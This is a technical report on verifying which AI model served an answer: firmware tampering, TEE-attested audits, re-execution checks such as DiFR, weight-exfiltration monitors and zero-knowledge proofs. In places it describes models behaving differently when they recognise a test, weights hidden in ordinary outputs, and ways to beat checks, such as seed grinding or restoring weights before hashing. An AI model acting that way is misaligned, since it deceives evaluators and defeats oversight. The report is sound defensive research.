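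The model hash would probably not have revealed the change. Software computes the hash when it loads the files, and Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an alteration made "after the normal verification steps have completed". A receipt would still have identified the right model and had a valid signature.

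Start-up measurements could reveal such a compromise only if they covered the affected component. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists the BIOS, the first software to run at start-up, but this is the virtual machine's BIOS, not the physical server's. The GPU's report covers the GPU's firmware. Neither would show a change to the server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the machine remotely. NVIDIA warns that these controllers can change BIOS settings and install firmware, and that they often run outside normal security monitoring. A verifier would need signed measurements of the controller and the physical server's firmware, from a chip that neither of them can alter.

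Even those measurements might match if the attacker changed only the contents of memory. The workload could catch this by hashing the weights again at intervals while they are in use. This would probably add little delay, since an H100 can read its whole memory in a fraction of a second. But an attacker could restore the original weights before each check if they knew the schedule, or fake the result if they controlled the hashing program. Running recorded prompts again on a clean machine would test the answers directly, although a small bias might show up in only a few of them. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes one of Eclypsium's examples, a model nudged towards writing code with weaker security checks.

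This kind of attack may be easier to prevent than to detect. According to 何, NVIDIA responded that strong memory-access protections block it, which suggests that the demonstration ran without them. A TEE is meant to provide such protection, so the result is more a reason to turn on confidential mode than evidence that the mode fails.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a product that compares a machine's firmware with 15 million known-good images, and Eclypsium (2025) announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups. 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the findings, so the risk is probably real. The product would help against modified firmware, but comparing firmware images can't detect a change to weights already in memory.

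## Attestable Audits: linking test results to the model that is served

A customer who reads a model hash on a receipt usually wants to know whether anybody has tested that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links the hash to test results. It runs a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method) inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement of which model was tested on which benchmark. Imamura's similarly named scheme, described earlier, audits a program's source code instead.

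The audit runs in a TEE because the developer doesn't want to give the auditor the model's weights, which are a trade secret, and the auditor doesn't want to give the developer the test questions, which could end up in the next model's training data.

### The protocol in steps

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and on the code that asks and scores them.
2. If the model is too large for the audit machine, the developer first sends it, encrypted, to a TEE that quantizes it, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits. The TEE hashes both versions, returns the smaller one encrypted, and publishes an attestation that links the two hashes.
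3. A fresh TEE starts for the audit, generates a key pair, and publishes an attestation that covers its software and its public key.
4. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the questions and code.
5. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither party's code can interfere with the rest of the program. Only an overall score comes out.
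6. The TEE sends the score to a transparency log, with an attestation that covers the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down.
7. Another TEE serves the model to customers. It downloads the earlier attestations, hashes the model it has received, and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. With each answer it returns a new attestation that covers the model hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

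In step 6, Schnabl and colleagues intend the attestation to cover the score, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. If a programmer implemented the pseudocode as written, somebody could attach a better score to a genuine attestation.

### Speed, cost and limits

The prototype ran the openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits per weight on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (user messages, a few of which try to trick the model into misbehaving). Only ToxicChat is a safety test in the usual sense.

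| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches their price for a CPU without an enclave. Based on their table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, since the enclave slowed the CPU by only a tenth. They expect a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

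Attestable Audits had to use a quantized model because the enclave's memory was limited, and quantization probably explains part of the lower MMLU score. Everyone also has to trust Amazon. Repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would let each verifier choose whom to trust, but one broken TEE could then leak the weights and the questions. The design also relies on memory encryption to stop physical attackers. Four months after the paper appeared, the TEE.fail attack undermined that assumption for Intel and AMD servers.

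### Audits on GPUs

Later work has removed the first two limits, at least for models that fit on one GPU. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran an attested MMLU test of unquantized Llama-3.1-8B on an Intel TDX machine with an H100. The test took 7.9 minutes, including about 12 seconds for hashing and attestation. When the questions stayed on an unprotected disk and the software hashed each one as it read it, the extra time rose to about a minute. Both overheads were measured against a machine already in confidential mode, so they exclude any slowdown from the mode itself.

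Llama's weights are public, so that test had no secret model to protect. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial with Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, tested the model inside an H100 enclave with reserve prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only the small public model GPT-2 and five public benchmark questions.

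Each side planned to approve the other's code before it ran. A party could black out secret passages if software confirmed that they called only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out. This proved too hard for Gemini, whose code depends on proprietary components, so AVERI accepted code it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system bit for bit, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

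Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. AVERI's prompts were safer than they would have been in an ordinary request to Google's public service, but their secrecy still depended heavily on Google. The trial was also about secrecy, not about linking test results to a served model. Trask and colleagues report no scores and describe no published model hash that a Gemini customer could compare with a receipt.

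For larger models, the obstacle was that a protected workload could use only one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still lists this as the central limitation. Two months later, the post *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) described an evaluation set-up that ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the evaluation on a service from Tinfoil, which also published the post. Confidential mode slowed inference by about 7% in ordinary use and by about 33% when the auditor's tools copied out the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Bundling the CPU's instructions to the GPU would limit the slowdown, but those tools prevent it.

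Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

### From the tested model to the answer

Suppose the clinic's provider had its model audited in March, and the clinic received the disputed answer in June. The clinic now has two records (with invented hashes):

| Record | Date | Model hash | Other contents |
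|---|---|---|---|
| Audit attestation, from the log | 3 March | 7c1f… | Hash of the test; 12 unsafe replies out of 500 |
| Receipt | 12 June | 7c1f… | Hashes of the clinic's request and the reply |

The clinic checks both records against the hardware's attestations and sees that the model hashes match. It also has to confirm that an auditor it trusts vouches for the test hash, because a worthless test that gives every model full marks would get an equally valid attestation. If these checks pass, the clinic has good evidence that the model that answered in June is the one tested in March.

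The hashes match only if both programs hashed the same files in the same way. If the audit used a quantized copy, the clinic also needs the attestation from step 2, and the chain shows only that a compressed copy passed the test. Schnabl and colleagues treat such an audit as a valid approximation for the full model. In their toxicity test, the quantized model gave 12 toxic replies and the 16-bit model gave 13, which fits that view, but these numbers are too small to reveal a modest difference.

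In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) had already proposed linking a model's test results to its answers through a single hash of the model's weights, using mathematical proofs instead of trusted hardware.

The chain makes it hard to test one model and serve another, whether deliberately or by mistake. It does less to prevent selective reporting. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. An attested score would at least require the developer to serve the variant that earned it. But the developer could also test one variant repeatedly and publish the best run. The quantized Llama scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU across three CPU set-ups, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to random sampling. Because each audit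 TEE publishes an attestation before it receives the model, a log that kept these attestations would show how many audits had begun. An operator might be able to keep a bad result out of the log, but the log would still show an audit with no result.

### What a matching hash implies about behaviour

The chain identifies the weights and records how they scored on one set of questions. It doesn't show that the answer the clinic received was true, since a model that has learned false information about a drug still has a valid hash. The receipt covers only the input and output, so the clinic also can't tell whether the model approved the drug for sound pharmacological reasons or because the question's wording suggested a yes.

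A good score is also weak evidence about other inputs. If a model gave no unsafe replies to 500 test prompts, its true rate of unsafe replies could be as high as 0.6%, because at that rate it would pass about one time in twenty (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A service that gives a million answers a day could then produce 6,000 unsafe ones. This estimate assumes that customers' questions are similar to the test prompts.

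The same weights can even answer the same question differently under different sampling settings. Suppose the auditor had asked the clinic's exact question, whether it is safe to add this drug. The correct answer is "No", and the model gives "No" a probability of 90% and "Yes" 10%. The auditor uses the sampling settings that Schnabl and colleagues chose for ToxicChat, a temperature of 0.3 and a top-p of 0.75. Top-p limits the model to the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 75%. "No" meets that threshold alone, so the model answers "No" every time and passes.

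The provider then serves the model at temperature 1 with no top-p limit, perhaps because customers like more varied answers. One customer in ten is now told "Yes", even though the hash matches, the audit score is genuine and every statement in the receipt is accurate. The lower temperature alone would have hidden most of the problem, since at 0.3 with no top-p limit the chance of "Yes" is 1/(1 + 9^(1/0.3)), or about 1 in 1,500.

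Other changes could have the same effect. The provider might add a system prompt that asks for short, reassuring answers, or connect the model to a drug database with an outdated entry. It might also compress the weights after hashing them, which could shift the 90% and 10%. A fuller receipt could record much of this:

| What changed | What a receipt could include | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
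| System prompt | Hash of the system prompt | Its wording, unless the provider discloses it |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p and random seed | Whether the software really used them |
| Tools | Hashes of the tool list and of each tool's reply | Whether the reply was correct |
| Numerical precision | Number format, and a hash of the weights after compression | Small differences in the GPU's arithmetic |

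Existing formats cover parts of this list. The chat record that Chantasantitam and colleagues propose includes hashes of the tokenizer and the whole conversation, but has no separate field for sampling settings. In their prototype, attestation increased the time for a single answer from Llama from 15 to 43 seconds, mainly because the software hashed the full model. In a session of 50 questions, it hashed the model once, and the total time rose from 227 to 256 seconds.

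These extra fields help only if the audit recorded them too. An auditor could hash the weights, system prompt, settings and tool list together and test that configuration. Every edit to the system prompt would then require a new audit, which is reasonable for an automatic test that takes eight minutes but not for weeks of work by human testers.

A fixed configuration does not prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the model may then follow those instructions even though its hash still matches and every cryptographic check passes.

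### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test.

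Even a perfect record of a test can't show whether a model behaves differently with real users. Suppose a model gives no harmful replies to 500 prompts that look like test questions, but gives harmful replies to 5% of real users. Both behaviours come from the same weights, so they share one hash. The attestation correctly reports zero harmful replies out of 500, and the customers' receipts correctly identify the tested model. Better hardware security would not reveal the difference, but it would make people more confident in the misleading test result.

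Receipts are more useful when the operator, rather than the model, recognises the tester. An operator that gave evaluators a safer model than it gave the public would have to issue receipts with two different hashes or falsify some of them. Keeping the questions secret, as in the Gemini trial, prevents the developer from training on them, but the model still receives each question and may identify it as a test.

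Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. Until researchers settle the question, a customer shouldn't assume that a good attested score will carry over to real use.

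Protected hardware may also help by giving auditors access to a model's internals. Hua and colleagues adjusted their model's activations during a test and got it to behave as it did with real users. Developers rarely allow outsiders that kind of access because it could expose the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference paper, proposes a standard interface through which auditors could study a model's internals inside a TEE without obtaining the weights. Pour Demain's set-up for GLM-5.1 already supports reading and steering activations.

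Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also detect a model that tampers with its own weights or sandbox during a test, because the hash would no longer match. That would work only if the machine kept measuring its software while it ran, and the systems described so far measure software when it loads.

### What records of real use add

If a model behaves differently in tests, the evidence will be in its answers to real users. Suppose an investigator collects 2,000 of the provider's prompts and replies, uses the receipts to confirm that nobody has edited them, and scores them with the audit's method. The audit found 2.4% unsafe replies and the investigator finds 6%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Users may have asked harder questions, the provider may have changed the settings, or the model may have recognised the test. The investigator can begin to separate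 these explanations by rerunning the real prompts under the audit's settings.

An investigator can also compare records from different months to see whether the model changed. If complaints about drug advice began in May and the model hash changed on 28 April, the investigator knows which two models to compare. If the hash stayed the same, the cause is more likely to be a new system prompt, setting or tool.

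Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take an attested answer to a regulator to show what an audit had missed. They also suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The system proposed by South and colleagues would let customers challenge a suspicious answer and demand proof of which model produced it.

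All these uses require somebody to keep the text, since nobody can judge a reply from its hash. Providers may have promised to delete the text, and customers who volunteer their copies are more likely to have had a bad experience, which would inflate the 6%. A random sample would be less biased, but the investigator could draw one only from a log that included every answer.

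## DiFR: checking a record by running the model again

A receipt can contain correct hashes of a model, a prompt and an answer even if that model never produced that answer. To check whether it did, a verifier runs the recorded input through the model again and compares the result with the record. However, even accurate records often fail an exact comparison.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

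Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. It computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. But it computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

A language model does billions of additions for every token, in an order that can vary between runs. A GPU processes many customers' requests together in a batch and divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the clinic's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. It can also depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the work and the software version. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, can vary more, because a tiny numerical change may send a token through a different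 sub-network.

Most of these differences don't change the text. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times. The model gave 80 different answers, even though it always took the most likely token.

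Thinking Machines Lab also showed that special GPU code can remove much of this variation if the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. A verifier with the same set-up can then check that the two results are equal, as EigenAI does. Large services often mix GPU types and serving software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need a statistical comparison.

The other source of variation is deliberate random sampling, in which services usually pick each token according to the probabilities the model assigns. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the operator records the seed, a verifier can repeat the random choices, and only the rounding differences remain.

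### How Token-DiFR scores an answer

Karvonen and colleagues call their method Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It works as follows:

1. The operator answers a prompt and records the prompt, the answer, the seed and the sampling settings.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into its own trusted copy of the model. For every position in the answer, the model returns a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next.
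3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the operator's software should have picked at each position.
4. It measures the gap between that token and the recorded one.
5. It averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

In step 2 the verifier always continues from the recorded text, so one differing token doesn't invalidate the comparison of later ones. This also saves time, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text together, typically three to five times as fast as it can write new text.

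The formula depends on how the software picks tokens. The widely used serving program vLLM adds a random number g to each token's logit ℓ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z(token) = ℓ(token) + T × g(token)

gap = z(expected token) − z(recorded token)

Suppose the clinic asks whether a drug is safe to add, the temperature is 1, and the model has three candidates for its first token:

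| Candidate | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total | Gap if the record contains this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 4.0 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Yes | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Maybe | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The expected token is "No". If the record contains "Yes", rounding on the operator's machine could explain the small gap, but it could hardly explain "Maybe". In honest runs of the model Qwen3-8B, only about one token in a thousand had a gap above 0.21. With the same model compressed to 4 bits per weight, about one token in a hundred had a gap above 1.36. One small gap therefore proves little, but frequent large gaps are strong evidence. The method caps each gap so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average.

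Knowing the seed makes the test sensitive. Without it, a verifier would know only that the model outputs "Yes" about 18% of the time, so a "Yes" would be unremarkable. API-TAIL, the method for auditing model services described earlier, has to work with that weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues also found that an operator can pass a test based on average surprise by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average looks right, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

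### Recording the model's internal state

When the recorded token matches the expected one, Token-DiFR provides no further information about that position. A second method, Activation-DiFR, also uses the model's activations. A typical modern model has at least 4,096 activations per token, which is too many to store for every answer, so the operator and the verifier multiply them by the same random matrix to get a much shorter list, such as eight numbers. This roughly preserves distances, so activations that are close produce short lists that are also close. The operator saves its short list as a fingerprint, and the verifier measures the distance between that fingerprint and its own list.

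An operator that answered with a cheaper model would also have to run the advertised model to produce the right fingerprints, which would cancel the saving. But the fingerprints don't show where the text came from. An operator could write an answer by hand, feed it through the advertised model and record the right fingerprints. A verifier who suspects that the model didn't generate the text also needs Token-DiFR.

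### What the tests found

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 chat prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The reference set-up used 16-bit weights and sampled from the 50 most likely tokens, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up gets a worse score than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

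On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. Activation-DiFR reached 0.9997 from two tokens. An auditor also needs few false alarms, so the researchers calculated a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%:

| Change to Qwen3-30B-A3B | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 3,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
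|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits is a milder shortcut than compressing the weights. Activation-DiFR can't detect a wrong seed or temperature because neither affects the activations for a given text.

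Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens because even a compressed model usually picks the expected token. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B did so 93% of the time, compared with roughly 97% or more for honest runs.

The small temperature change escaped detection partly because the honest runs came from several types of GPU, which widened the range of gaps that counted as normal. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Differences in serving software can have a larger effect than differences in GPU type. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest run on Hugging Face's software differed from the vLLM reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of the honest group. An honest operator with unusual software could therefore fail the test unless the two sides agreed beforehand on acceptable software.

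None of the tests included speculative decoding, a common speedup technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check it, but the operator would also have to record how the software arrived at each token.

### Detecting stolen weights in the output

The same comparison can help protect a developer against theft of a model's weights. A hacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The hidden data would change some of the tokens, and comparing the answers with the output of a clean copy of the model could reveal the changes.

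Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this idea on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They calculated the most data that anyone could hide in tokens their checks would accept, rather than simulating a thief. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was under 0.5% of the output's capacity. They estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the introduction.

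That study scored single tokens but left open how to combine the scores. A patient thief could stay below any threshold for a single token, and a monitor that raised an alarm at the first odd token would eventually raise a false alarm on an honest server. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) addresses this by combining evidence across whole answers. Its monitor first estimates from trusted traffic how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain. It then tracks an evidence value that starts at 1 and rises when such answers become more frequent than that estimate. It raises an alarm when the value reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is below 1%, provided that the prompts and the serving system stay similar to those behind the trusted traffic.

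When the simulated thief did not know the seed, the monitor caught every attack on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A simple alarm based on the 2025 study's token scores missed all these attacks and raised false alarms on every honest sequence. The 2025 study did not specify an alarm rule, so this result is evidence against only one way of using its scores and does not contradict the limit it calculated.

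A thief who knew the seed was much harder to catch. The table shows the share of attacks that the monitor detected within 250 answers at three leak rates:

| Model | Honest tokens that differ on re-execution | Lowest leak rate | Middle leak rate | Highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
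| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |

The two models at the bottom are mixture-of-experts models, and their answers vary more in honest runs. This makes a thief harder to detect, although four models are too few to show that the design is the cause. The percentages are less certain than 1,000 trials would suggest, because every trial resamples the same 250 answers per setting.

All the leak rates in the table were low. At the highest rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 250 trillion tokens to copy a one-terabyte model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a small secret could still leak.

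A dishonest operator usually knows the seed, so it has the same advantage over an auditor. In the clinic example, "Yes" was only 0.2 behind "No" after the random numbers were added, even though the model prefers "No" by a wide margin without them. An operator that wanted a "Yes" could write it into the record, and a verifier who checked only that one answer could not rule out rounding as the cause.

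### How many records to check

A verifier doesn't need to rerun everything, just as customers don't all need to look up their answers in a log. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks include at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of records are false and 3,200 checks find at least one of them about 96% of the time. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% are false, 460 checks find at least one with 99% probability. These probabilities are almost the same for a log of a billion records as for a log of a million.

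Checking a record this way costs little. If answers average 500 tokens, 3,200 of them contain 1.6 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens, and checking it is cheaper, though long prompts and very large models would raise the cost.

The rule holds only for records that the operator kept. If the operator deleted the false records or never made them, every check will pass, and the verifier needs the methods for finding missing records described in the section on transparency logs. The operator also mustn't know in advance which records the verifier will choose. To prevent this, the operator can commit to the whole log first, for example with a tree head signed by witnesses, and the verifier can then draw its random sample.

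The formula also assumes that every check is conclusive, but re-execution can flag honest records and miss false ones. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of honest records. Among 3,200 records, of which 0.1% are false, the verifier would expect about 32 false alarms and about three false records. If the check also missed half of the false records, the chance of flagging at least one of them would fall from 96% to about 80%. Averaging the scores over the whole sample works best when the fault affects most answers, as compression does. To find a few forged answers among thousands of honest ones, the verifier needs strong evidence about each answer, which can come from sources such as long answers or activation fingerprints.

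### What a receipt would have to contain

In the AIR draft, Tsyrulnikov is much less hopeful about re-execution, doubting that a verifier could reproduce a response to confirm its sampling settings. On this view, a verifier could reject a receipt that states the wrong temperature but could not tell whether the software used the stated temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact reproduction is rarely possible, but they show that a verifier can often test the settings anyway. Rounding produces few and mostly small gaps, while a wrong seed or a compressed model produces more and larger ones. Tsyrulnikov's conclusion is therefore too strong for long answers or large batches, if the operator discloses what the verifier needs. It is about right for a one-word reply to a clinic, and for small changes in temperature when the operator and verifier use different hardware.

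AIR receipts in their current form don't contain enough for Token-DiFR:

| What the verifier needs | What AIR provides |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | A hash of the files |
| The exact tokens that the model read, including any system prompt | A hash of the request, which may differ from what the model read |
| The exact tokens of the answer | A hash of the response |
| The seed, and the method for turning it into random numbers | Nothing |
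| Temperature, top-p and similar settings | Nothing |
| Number format, software version and type of GPU | Measurements that may identify the software, but nothing about the GPU |
| Activation fingerprints (only for Activation-DiFR) | Nothing |

The receipt could stay small by including only the seed, the settings and hashes of everything else, while the operator stored the full text and the fingerprints. The record needs to include the tokens as well as the text because the comparison works token by token, and the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

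A recorded seed also gives a dishonest operator a new way to cheat. An operator that picks the seed can try one after another until it gets the answer it wants, then record only the last attempt. In the clinic example, it would need about six attempts on average to get a "Yes", and the record would pass Token-DiFR perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require that the seed come from a trusted source and be tied to the request, and that auditors can check the number of retries. One solution would be to derive the seed from the nonce that an AIR client can already send with its request. The operator could still try small changes to the system prompt, so the receipt would also have to fix the prompt's exact wording.

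### Who may hold the weights

Anyone can rerun a model whose weights are public. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most likely token, so they needed no seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed reference model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean worse service. A dishonest company could pass such a test by running the full model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero.

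For closed models, the obvious verifier is the developer, which could use re-execution to look for hacked servers and software faults. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three studies of the method. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault had degraded its service for weeks before anyone found it, and had sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a sampling fault that affected 1% of tokens, and detected it within 10,000 tokens even on Qwen3-30B-A3B by giving more weight to rare, large gaps. But a developer's check of its own records doesn't help a customer or regulator who distrusts the developer.

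Giving a regulator a copy of the weights would solve that problem, but the weights could then be stolen from the regulator too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest an isolated verification server that sends out little more than its verdicts. The server could be slow and simple because it checks only a sample, and it could run inside a TEE. They designed it for a developer's own use, but an outside auditor could use a similar machine the way Attestable Audits uses enclaves. The auditor would then have to trust the TEE, and the machine would also need the customers' prompts and answers.

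Neither of two rival states would accept a rerun on a machine that the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues, who mainly propose hashing all of a data centre's traffic, assume that the operator would rerun challenged records under supervision in a separate facility. Inspectors would learn whether the results match without seeing the text. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover the facility's design, and they acknowledge that precise replay is still a challenge. The facility would also need hardware that both states trust. A mathematical proof of the computation would remove the need to rerun the model, so the verifier would not have to hold the weights.

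## FlashProve: a mathematical proof in place of a trusted chip

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source program that produces mathematical proofs of inference. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that matches only one set of weights. The operator can then produce a proof that a model with those weights gives a certain output for a certain input. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof because the customer learns nothing from it about the weights.

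Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists eight contributors, from Anthropic, the universities EPFL and MIT, the company StarkWare and elsewhere. Roy Rinberg, listed first, is also the first author of the weight-theft study in the previous section. Anthropic had publicly promised such a prototype, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research workshop. Participants focused particularly on proving which version of a model is running.

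### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, in which the software multiplies one grid of numbers by another. In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check such a product. Suppose an operator multiplies A by B and reports the result C:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
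    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and does three small calculations:

1. Multiply B by the random numbers: 5×3 + 6×5 = 45, and 7×3 + 8×5 = 61.
2. Multiply A by those results: 1×45 + 2×61 = 167, and 3×45 + 4×61 = 379.
3. Multiply C by the random numbers: 19×3 + 22×5 = 167, and 43×3 + 50×5 = 379.

Steps 2 and 3 agree, so C passes. If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, step 3 would have given 384 and the check would have failed.

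A false result can pass by chance. The 51 would have passed if the second random number had been 0. But if the verifier draws each number from a billion possible values, the chance that a false result passes is at most one in a billion.

For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, while computing the product takes only 8. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million.

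The verifier must pick the random numbers after the operator reports C. An operator that knew the numbers would be 3 and 5 could report 48 and 47 in the bottom row, and step 3 would still give 379.

### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' check isn't enough for a closed model, because the verifier needs to see all three matrices, and one of them holds the weights. The check also doesn't cover the rounding, comparisons and other functions in a language model that aren't matrix products.

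The proof system therefore turns every step into equations. If the model divides 47 by 10 and keeps only the whole part, 4, the equation is 47 = 10×4 + 7, with the condition that the remainder is between 0 and 9. To show that a token had the highest score, the operator shows that its score minus each other token's score is never negative. Multiplying each equation by its own random number and adding the results reduces millions of equations to a few. If any original equation is false, at least one of the combined equations is almost certainly false too, for the same reason that Freivalds' check works.

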